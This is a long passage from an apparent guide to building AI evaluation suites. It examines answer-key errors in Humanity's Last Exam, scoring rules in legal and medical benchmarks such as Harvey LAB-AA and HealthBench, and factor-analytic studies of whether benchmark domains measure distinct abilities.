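Humanity's Last Exam combines very different kinds of question in one score. One sample question requires obscure anatomical knowledge about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires a chain of deductions to work out for which classes of graph a certain random process settles into a uniform distribution. HLE-Diamond, the refined version, has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions, with a separate score for each half. If Model A got 50% for knowledge and 80% for reasoning, and Model B got 70% and 60%, both would score 65% overall. A reader would need the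 separate scores to see that Model A better suits a laboratory that has a good library but needs help with deductions. Testing whether the two halves measure distinct abilities requires factor analysis.

HLE-Diamond also partly tests vision, because 272 of its 1,000 questions come with an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that cannot accept images only the text, but still grades them on every question. A model that answered all the text questions correctly and none of the others would score about 73%. A builder who wants to measure scientific knowledge separately from vision should report the score on the 728 text questions on its own. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the full set when Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 of its index in October 2026.

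CritPt answers are much harder to guess. The problems come from research-level physics, and the answer may be a formula or a working function. Artificial Analysis gives the model Python but no internet access, and allows it up to 50 turns. As with FrontierMath, only the final answer counts. The second version of CritPt corrected errors, typos and problems that did not supply enough information.

The Artificial Analysis index counts only 40 of the 70 problems, because the company removed the 30 that seven frontier models had each solved in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the rest gets 50% on the hard subset but 71% on the full set. A weaker model that fails some of the 30 loses no points for them on the subset. The subset is therefore better for ranking the leading models, while the full set gives a better estimate of how much of this physics a model can do. Both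 sets are small, and a score near 50% on 40 problems has a standard error of about 8 points.

Terminal-Bench-Science comes closest to testing the work scientists do at a computer. Researchers based the tasks on real scientific practice, and a model may take up to 1,000 steps on each. It passes a task only if its work passes every test. This measures whether the model can complete an analysis, but not whether it can choose a worthwhile research question or run a laboratory experiment. The 70 tasks include 19 from the life sciences and only eight from the earth sciences, so one task changes the earth sciences score by 12.5 points. A suite can use the total score, but the scores for individual sciences are too noisy to report separately.

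Evidence from biology suggests that question tests can make a model look readier for research than it is. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, from 2025, compared 27 models on eight sets of questions. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as virology experts on the text part of a virology test. A year later, OpenAI published 750 tasks meant to resemble real life-science research. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, passed only 36.1% of them. It passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those that involved files or web links. The two results are not directly comparable, because the virology test had a human baseline and Slashdot gives none for the research tasks. Still, the lower pass rate on tasks with files or links is a reason to include some tasks with messy materials, since a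 suite of neatly written questions would miss this weakness.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The way Humanity's Last Exam was built made errors in the answer key more likely. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool and tried each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question passed only if all the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, and reviewers with graduate degrees then selected the best. The organisers did not expect these reviewers to verify every solution in full.

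A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, so 190 of those remain. A model that correctly answers one of the 50 faulty questions disagrees with the key, so the filter marks the model wrong and keeps the question. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions remain, and they make up 21% of the 240 questions left, up from 5% of the original set.

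In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that about 29% of the answers conflicted with published evidence. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, reported lower figures. They had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions, revised the exam based on the results, and repeated this with another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, they found a rate of about 18% when several reviewers discussed each question with its author, but 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap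 between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a disagreement.

Phan and colleagues defend the more lenient rule by pointing out, fairly, that a lone reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that settles a question. Their other explanations are less reassuring. Some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders can rarely confirm from published work, so a model that gives the published answer could be marked wrong. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, which is a matter of judgement.

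Even at the lower figure, a perfect model would score only about 85% if every disputed answer were wrong, with a sampling error of about 5 points. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Further gains on the original exam may soon come from matching its wrong answers, especially because the questions and answers have been public since 2025.

After the exam's release, its makers paid people to report errors, and they removed questions that a model could answer after an easy web search. FutureHouse published its own vetted subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and HLE-Diamond keeps only 1,000 refined questions. Scores on these versions are not comparable. Phan and colleagues warn that a high score would demonstrate expert performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

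### Legal exams and types of legal reasoning

Early claims about models' legal ability relied on an existing test, the bar exam. OpenAI used it in its report on GPT-4, and *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common objection that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Exam candidates are given the facts, whereas practising lawyers have to find them in a pile of documents and work out what the client needs.

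LegalBench, which Guha, Nyarko and colleagues released in 2023, tried to break legal work into parts. It has 162 tasks covering six types of legal reasoning. In a dispute over a tenant's deposit, they would be:

- Issue-spotting: noticing that the facts raise a question about the deposit at all.
- Rule-recall: stating the law on deposits.
- Rule-application: explaining how that law applies to this tenant.
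- Rule-conclusion: saying who should win, without having to explain why.
- Interpretation: working out what a clause in the lease means.
- Rhetorical understanding: recognising what kind of argument the landlord's lawyer is making.

This division is still useful for checking a suite's coverage. A model that reaches the right conclusion but cannot explain it may have memorised similar cases. However, LegalBench is dated as a test of current models. Many of its tasks involve labelling a short passage, for example by whether a contract clause covers a certain subject, whereas a lawyer's finished work is much longer.

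LEXam (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) requires more writing. Its 4,886 questions come from 340 exams in 116 law courses at the University of Zurich. Of these, 2,841 require a long written answer, which a judge model compares with a reference answer, and the other 2,045 are multiple-choice. The written questions can show whether a model builds an argument in the right order, but because they are exam questions, the relevant facts are already selected.

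Jurisdiction complicates any comparison between such tests. A customer in the European Union can generally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but American federal law has no such general right. The question "Can she return the shoes?" therefore has no correct answer without her location and a date, because legislatures change the rules. LegalBench draws largely on American law and LEXam largely on Swiss and European law, with many questions in German. If Model A scores higher on one and Model B on the other, the reason may be familiarity with a country or a language, and neither result shows which model is better at law in general. A builder should name the jurisdictions in the suite's claim, or set shares for them as for domains.

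Lawyers in the same jurisdiction may also reasonably disagree. If a contract requires delivery "promptly", one lawyer may think ten days is too long and another may not. The builder can drop the question, accept either answer if the model argues it well, or require the model to identify both readings and say which is stronger. Dropping it makes grading more reliable but removes the kind of problem clients most need a lawyer for. The third option is usually best for open-ended work, because two lawyers who disagree about the clause can still agree that a good memo should mention both readings.

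In a 2026 paper cited by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, Guha and others argue that most legal benchmarks are either published in full, which risks contamination, or reported through selected findings in terms too broad to be useful. Keeping a test private while publishing a detailed account of its method reduces both problems.

### Harvey LAB-AA and the all-pass rule

Harvey LAB-AA is a test of that kind. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, wrote its 120 private tasks, which cover 24 areas of legal practice. The model has to produce documents that a law firm might send out, such as memos, summaries of witness testimony and contracts with tracked changes. Artificial Analysis runs and scores each task as follows:

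1. The model reads the case documents on a computer without internet access and writes the required files, taking up to 200 turns.
2. Three judge models, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, each decide whether the work meets every criterion in the task's rubric. A rubric has between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55.
3. The provisional score is the share of judges that passed all the criteria. If two judges pass everything and the third rejects one criterion, the score is 2/3.
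4. In a separate check, a judge model lists statements that may be false or invented. A second, sceptical judge re-examines each one against the case documents and either dismisses it or upholds it as minor or material.
5. One material invention reduces the task's score to zero, however well the work did on the rubric.

Using three judges reduces the effect of any bias a judge has towards models from its own family. But the rule in step 3 is stricter than a majority vote. If each judge rejects a different criterion, the task scores zero, even though at least two judges accepted each criterion.

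An all-pass rule over so many criteria also magnifies small differences between models. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of meeting each of 55 criteria. If that chance is 95%, it meets all of them 6% of the time. At 98% it does so 33% of the time, and at 99%, 58%. Real failures tend to occur together, because a model that misreads a key document will fail several criteria, so actual all-pass rates should fall less steeply. Even so, two models that meet nearly the same share of criteria can have very different headline scores.

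This is useful if one omission makes a document unusable, but not every criterion is that important, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which allows one or two missed criteria. In the example, a model with a 98% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 70% of the time instead of 33% if it could miss one. A builder who sees a jump that large should look at which criteria the model misses before calling it unreliable.

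The heavy penalty for inventions is better justified. In Harvey's own studies, legal experts who compared two otherwise thorough answers often chose between them based on whether they contained inventions. Version 1.1 of the test therefore added the check for inventions and replaced the share of criteria met with the all-pass score as its headline result.

That check covers only the facts of the case, not citations to case law or statutes. It catches statements that contradict the documents, quotations that do not appear in them, and specific claims about the matter that nothing in the record supports. A judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over made-up cases. Those cases would not have triggered the zero score, although a rubric criterion might have caught them. A suite meant to measure legal accuracy needs another test in which someone looks up the cited authorities.

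Results for single areas of practice are nearly useless, because each area has only five tasks. With three judges, an area's score can move only in steps of 1/15, and one bad task lowers it by 20 points. The standard error for the whole test is between 4 and 5 points near a score of 50%, so the test can separate a strong model from a mediocre one but not two models of similar ability.

### How HealthBench adds up points

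OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) gives partial credit. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote the rubrics. HealthBench Professional, from 2026, has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for advice on a case or for help with writing or research.

Each criterion carries points, and harmful or misleading content carries negative points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all the positive points. Suppose that a rubric for a question about a child's fever has these criteria:

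| Criterion | Points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need emergency care | +10 | Met | Met |
| Asks how old the child is | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to keep the child hydrated | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Met | Not met |

The positive points add up to 25. Model A earns 20 points but loses 8 for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children, so it scores 12/25, or 48%. Model B scores 18/25, or 72%. Under an all-pass rule both would score zero, although only Model A gave dangerous advice. Partial credit distinguishes between them, but it would also have let Model A offset the aspirin penalty with enough helpful remarks elsewhere, which no doctor would accept.

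The headline score is then adjusted for length. According to Artificial Analysis, a HealthBench reply loses 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains as much for every 500 below. If Model A's reply has 3,500 characters and Model B's has 1,500, their scores become 39% and 75%. On HealthBench Professional the rate is only 1.47 points, perhaps because clinicians have more use for detail. The adjustment removes much of the reward for mentioning everything, but the rates are conventions, and a patient who needs a careful explanation of three drugs may be better off with the longer reply. Artificial Analysis also reports unadjusted scores, so anyone comparing published scores should check which version they are using.

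A judge model, GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians on widely applicable criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1, and it did better than the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes. Its verdicts are therefore about as trustworthy as a typical doctor's, but doctors often disagree about complex cases. The comparison is also weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, which the physicians did not re-grade for it.

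### From exam questions to patients

HealthBench tests a single reply to a prewritten conversation, but real patients forget to mention symptoms, misunderstand advice and stop asking questions too soon. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

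When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and others did not pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered.

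The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now well out of date, and the participants were acting out a situation and weren't ill. Newer models may ask better questions, so the gap may have narrowed. The study still shows that a test in which the model gets a complete description can't establish how well it helps a patient. To support a claim about helping patients, a suite needs trials with people and should score what those people decide to do.

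### Applying this to the insurer

The insurer in the earlier example handles medical records and legal questions but does not treat anyone, so HealthBench is a poor fit for the 45% of its work that is medical. MLCR-AA, which tests reasoning over long medical records, fits better. Artificial Analysis describes its cases as synthetic records of roughly 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, with questions like those insurance claims reviewers face, such as what caused an injury and in what order the treatments took place. An answer passes if at least two of three judge models find it both complete and free of claims that contradict the record. The private set has only 60 questions, so if each counted as one independent trial, Models A and B would need to differ by about 18 points near a score of 50% for the gap to be statistically significant.

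Harvey LAB-AA has only five tasks per practice area, so few would be relevant to the 35% of the insurer's work that concerns law, and those may assume a different jurisdiction. The insurer would do better to take perhaps 100 closed claims, remove the names, and have two of its own lawyers write a rubric for each. The lawyers should mark a mistake as a blocker only if it would change a payment or mislead a claimant. They should also grade a sample of answers separately and rewrite any criterion on which they often disagree.

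## Checking whether the domains measure different abilities

A suite with five domains may measure fewer than five abilities. If the same models do well in every domain, the extra domains mostly repeat the same information. The suite's builder can check this by putting the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and seeing how closely the columns agree.

The table below adds four invented models to Models A and B. Models A, B and C are new, while D, E and F are two years older.

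| | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 69 |
| Model C | 80 | 78 | 60 |
| Model D | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Model E | 30 | 28 | 35 |
| Model F | 15 | 20 | 25 |

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two columns put the models in the same order. The evaluator ranks the models in each column, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

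ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and no two models tie. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. In mathematics the order is A, C, B, D, E, F, and in law it is B, C, A, D, E, F. Models A and B each move by two places and the rest stay put, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Mathematics and programming rank the models identically, so their correlation is 1.

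The other common measure, Pearson's correlation, uses the scores themselves and shows how closely they fit a straight line. Scores flatten out as a test becomes saturated, so the relation between two benchmarks is often curved, and ranks handle this better.

A high correlation lets an evaluator predict roughly where a model will stand on one test from where it stands on another, as long as the model resembles those in the table. It doesn't show that the two tests require the same ability, or that models score equally well on both, since subtracting 20 points from every model's law score wouldn't change its correlation with mathematics. Individual models can also score well above or below the prediction. Suppose that law scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a Pearson correlation of 0.9 with mathematics scores. Law scores predicted from mathematics scores would then have a typical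 error of 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 4.4 points, and about one model in twenty would score more than 8.5 points away from its prediction.

Psychologists use correlations to judge construct validity. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores correlate as strongly with geography trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, even though the models can solve mathematical problems.

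### Principal components and factors

Correlations compare two columns at a time, and a suite of 20 benchmarks has 190 pairs. Principal component analysis summarises the whole table:

1. Put all the columns on a common scale, so that each has the same variance (the same amount of spread).
2. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variance and is uncorrelated with the first. Continue until no variance is left.
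4. Do the same with tables of random numbers of the same size, and keep only the components that are larger than their random counterparts. This last step is called parallel analysis.

For the ranks in the invented table, the first component has weights of 0.60 for mathematics, 0.60 for programming and 0.54 for law, and it accounts for 90% of the variance. It is close to a plain average and mainly separates the new models from the old ones. The second component, with weights of 0.38, 0.38 and −0.84, accounts for the other 10%. It contrasts mathematics and programming with law, and Models A and B are at opposite ends of it. Somebody choosing between those two models needs to know about the second component, even though it accounts for little of the variance.

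Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis about where the scores come from. In its basic form,

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f is its list of hidden abilities (the factors), L contains the loadings, which give the strength of the link between each ability and each benchmark, and e is whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, such as a confusing answer format. Principal component analysis has no such error term, so a benchmark's quirks can end up in the components.

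If one factor explains everything that the benchmarks share, and the scores are standardised, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation were 0.90, the two benchmarks would have something else in common, and the analyst might add a second factor. The percentages of variance explained in different studies may not be comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of the common variance. Shares of the common variance are larger because they exclude the variance specific to each benchmark, e.

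### Correlations within and between categories

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks, which it had sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. One passage of the write-up swaps the same-category and different-category figures, and another mentions 17 benchmarks. Epoch AI's shorter summary, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, reports 15 benchmarks and a higher correlation within categories, which also fits the full write-up's conclusion.

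A benchmark's category therefore carries only a little information. The result does not extend directly to a five-domain suite, because neither law nor medicine had a category. The correlations for single pairs are also imprecise. Epoch AI required only five shared models per pair, and with five models, only identical or exactly opposite rankings are statistically significant. The medians are more reliable because they draw on many pairs.

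*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found even less separation. It compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which were said to test capabilities such as knowledge or reasoning. Among these 17, benchmarks for different capabilities often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. Some benchmarks agreed more with others that used the same scoring format than with others said to test the same thing. Scores on a multiple-choice law exam and a multiple-choice medical exam may therefore correlate partly because skill at eliminating options raises both.

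Desai and colleagues also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than their stated subject. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more similar to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks.

### Burnham's two components

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component, which Burnham calls general capability, explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

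The second component was barely larger than the second component of random data. Its largest positive weights were for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). Its largest negative weights were for two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

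Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar cases. This method makes similar models look more alike, so it may have enlarged the main component. Burnham treats the second component as suggestive, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, which makes it less likely to be pure chance.

### Deep and contingent explanations

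Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, while early large language models overtook specialised programs on many language tasks just by learning to predict ordinary web text.

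The difference matters most for domains that a suite leaves out. If the deep explanation is right, good scores in five domains are a reason to expect good work in a sixth, such as logistics. Under the contingent explanation, that is true only if the developer also prepared the model for logistics.

A model's gains in mathematics and law may come from better reasoning or from separate training in each domain. Scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and so cannot establish transfer, because both can produce the same scores and therefore the same correlations and components.

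Burnham regards the second component as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this view, though such training might still improve performance on other tasks. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that has not leaked into their training data, to see whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell what counts as unusual. Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others address the question more directly.

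### Single-factor results

Haznitrama and colleagues applied factor analysis to Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. In a one-factor model, the expected correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so any two of the ten should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

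The finding covers only those ten benchmarks and may not hold for others. The same researchers gave ten models a picture version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which found one dominant component in five benchmarks, also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, one of the five, and MMLU-Pro, which was not included. Both correlations come from few models, possibly as few as five in the second case, but they are still a reason to run the check on the suite's own tests rather than assume that a general factor covers them.

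In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) looked for separate abilities within one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. They gave 29 models its text-only multiple-choice questions and kept the 428 that at least one model got right. If chemistry were a distinct ability, the same models would tend to get chemistry questions right, so those questions should have similar patterns of right and wrong answers across the 29 models.

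The researchers summarised the patterns with three principal components. The exam's eight subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in those components. Some apparent grouping arises by chance, so the researchers also simulated 29 models that had only one ability each. The labels explained 3.1% on average in the simulations, and the real figure would have had to exceed 4.2% to be statistically significant.

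To check whether their method could have missed separate abilities, Sharma and colleagues then simulated models with two or three distinct abilities. The method detected them 79% of the time when the correlation between abilities was 0.8, but only about a third of the time when it was 0.9. The negative result therefore makes clearly separate abilities unlikely, but the method could have missed slightly separate ones.

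One of their four statistics suggested differences between subjects. Across pairs of subjects, the median rank correlation between models' accuracies was 0.43. In simulations where models differed in only a single ability, this median averaged about 0.68 and was as low as 0.43 in fewer than 1% of runs. The models' ranking therefore changes between subjects more than a single ability can explain, although the questions do not fall into groups by subject.

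The study covers about a sixth of the exam and leaves out the short-answer questions, which are the majority. Some subjects had few items, including 18 for engineering and 22 for chemistry. Average accuracy was only 17%, so lucky guesses may have hidden real differences, and the simulations did not account separately for guessing. The method can also detect only abilities that follow the subject labels. It could not have detected a split between recall and reasoning, for example, because every subject has both kinds of question. The result is a good reason to distrust a claim, based on these questions, that one model is better at chemistry and another at physics, but it does not show that the two halves of HLE-Diamond measure the same thing.

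### The effect of scale and date

The main objection to these general factors is that they may reflect which models the researchers compared. Among children aged 3 to 15, vocabulary correlates strongly with shoe size because both increase with age, but the correlation largely disappears among ten-year-olds. Similarly, newer and larger language models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores in two domains can correlate across models even if the abilities are unrelated.

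The table was invented to illustrate this. Mathematics and law scores have a correlation of 0.77 across all six models, but −1 among the three new ones, where models that are better at mathematics are worse at law. The positive correlation comes entirely from the gap between new and old models.

Some real datasets cover a very wide range of models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to MMLU questions in 56 subjects. The correlations between subjects ran from 0.49 to 0.99, with a median of 0.92. But the models had between 1 billion and 238 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and about 98% were community-made variants of a fairly small set of base models. A variant inherits much of its base model's profile, so the dataset may contain only a few dozen truly different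 models.

Epoch AI acknowledges the same problem in its own data. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, includes scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured the effect of release date using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variance in models' scores on that factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu subtracted the estimated rise in each benchmark's scores with release date and repeated the analysis, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%.

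Date therefore explains a good part of the general factor but far from all of it. Interpreting the part that disappears when the effect of date is removed is a matter of judgement. Zhu points out that later models have better data and training methods, so removing the effect of date also removes real progress. The general factor can fairly describe which models are better without showing that improving one ability improves the rest.

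Zhu's results also show why one statistical test may not settle whether a domain is distinct. Four of the twelve benchmarks represented paid professional or agentic work, and they did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu withheld each of the four in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors predicted the scores better than one. The improvement was small, about 4% of the variance in the withheld scores, and with some prediction methods one factor predicted better. The improvement also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, so the suite seems to contain more than one kind of information but not to divide neatly into professional work and everything else.

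### Kearns's test on withheld tasks

Kearns tried to include model size in the statistical model, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor.

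In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, a language model's size affects several hidden abilities, and those abilities affect its scores. Each ability can also vary for reasons other than size, and each task has its own error. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, because they cannot fall much below the guessing rate or rise above 100%. With these changes, the analysis found three sizeable factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. The first was most strongly linked to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of several steps.

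The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor in Kearns's thesis, and accounting for size added little. A version with the curve but no information about size split the variance into 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as the version that included size. This is a reason to doubt Kearns's conclusion that the general factor in earlier studies was best explained as a stand-in for size.

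A more demanding test is whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task that played no part in estimating them. Kearns withheld each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. The weakest 80% of scores on the withheld task then served to link it to those abilities, and Kearns used the link to predict the top 20%:

| Method | Average squared error on withheld scores |
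|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, working out when somebody could have been at a certain place, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two averages. The test supports the claim that scores on other tasks predict much more than size does, but it does not establish that Kearns's three factors describe ability better than the principal components they were meant to replace.

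### General and specific factors together

The choice need not be between one general ability and several separate ones. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard, a mathematics test, a test of following instructions and a test of reasoning about stories. For each structure they measured how badly it reproduced the correlations between items (RMSEA, where lower is better) and how well it predicted withheld answers (AUROC, where higher is better):

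| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability behind every answer | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that shapes each benchmark's own ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability, plus an unrelated extra ability for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
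| Correlated bifactor | As bifactor, but the extra abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which reproduces the correlations well and also predicts new answers well. The most flexible structure reproduces the correlations slightly better but predicts new answers much worse, which suggests that it has fitted noise.

In a bifactor model, a good GPQA score can come from general ability, something specific to GPQA, or both. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with language model size. Of the specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test, rose much with size. The specific factor for instruction following depended mainly on how developers had tuned the model after its initial training. Two models with the same total score can therefore have different mixes of general and specific abilities, and extra size would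 probably help them on different tests.

The specific factors don't prove that each benchmark measures its own ability. When the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark labels explain only part of what remains after the general factor. The results may also not carry over to frontier models, because the data come from open models on a leaderboard that closed in March 2025. They are still evidence against treating the domains as unrelated or replacing them all with one number.

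### Running the check on a suite

The builder should start with models that users might choose between, released within about a year of each other and similar in overall strength. *BenchScope* (2026) likewise treats the number of independent signals in a benchmark as dependent on which models are compared. Each base model should count once, however many variants or effort settings it has. Thirty models are better than ten, but a correlation of 0.50 across thirty models still has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73. If fewer suitable models exist, the builder can add older ones and remove the effects of date and size, as Zhu and Kearns did.

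When models are similar, their true differences are small, so random error makes up more of the variation in their scores and lowers the correlations between tests. The builder can estimate this effect from each test's reliability, which is the correlation between two equivalent versions of the test. Reliability can be calculated by running the test twice or splitting it into two comparable halves. Under the usual assumption that the errors are unrelated, the observed correlation between two tests equals the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. If a law test has a reliability of 0.8 and a medical test 0.7, their observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed 0.75, even if both measure exactly the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.80.

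Testing each domain in two formats, such as a multiple-choice exam and a written task, also helps. If law exam scores correlate more strongly with medical exam scores than with scores on the written legal task, the exams may be measuring exam-taking skill.

Another technique is to remove the effect of general capability and check whether the benchmarks in a domain still agree. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) did this for 12 benchmarks that are supposed to test competence in the physical world. It estimated general capability from nine other benchmarks, and removing its effect eliminated roughly half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks. A builder could do the same with several medical tests. If the results no longer agree at all, the tests offer little evidence of a separate medical ability.

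If mathematics and programming scores correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow, the builder can treat the two as one technical domain with one share in an overall ranking. That merger put Model B ahead of Model A in the earlier five-domain example, and the correlation would be a reason for it. The builder should still decide the rule for merging before seeing which model benefits.

A domain can be worth keeping even if its scores correlate highly with another's. The insurer's legal and medical tests might have a correlation of 0.95 and still both belong in its suite, because a missed filing deadline and a misread diagnosis harm claimants in different ways. If every model scores 15 points lower on the legal test, the insurer can learn only from that test that none of them is ready to handle legal claims unsupervised. A correlated domain also has to stay if the suite is meant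 to show that a model has no weak field, because the next model may do well in one domain and poorly in the other.

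## Testing whether ability carries over to unfamiliar work

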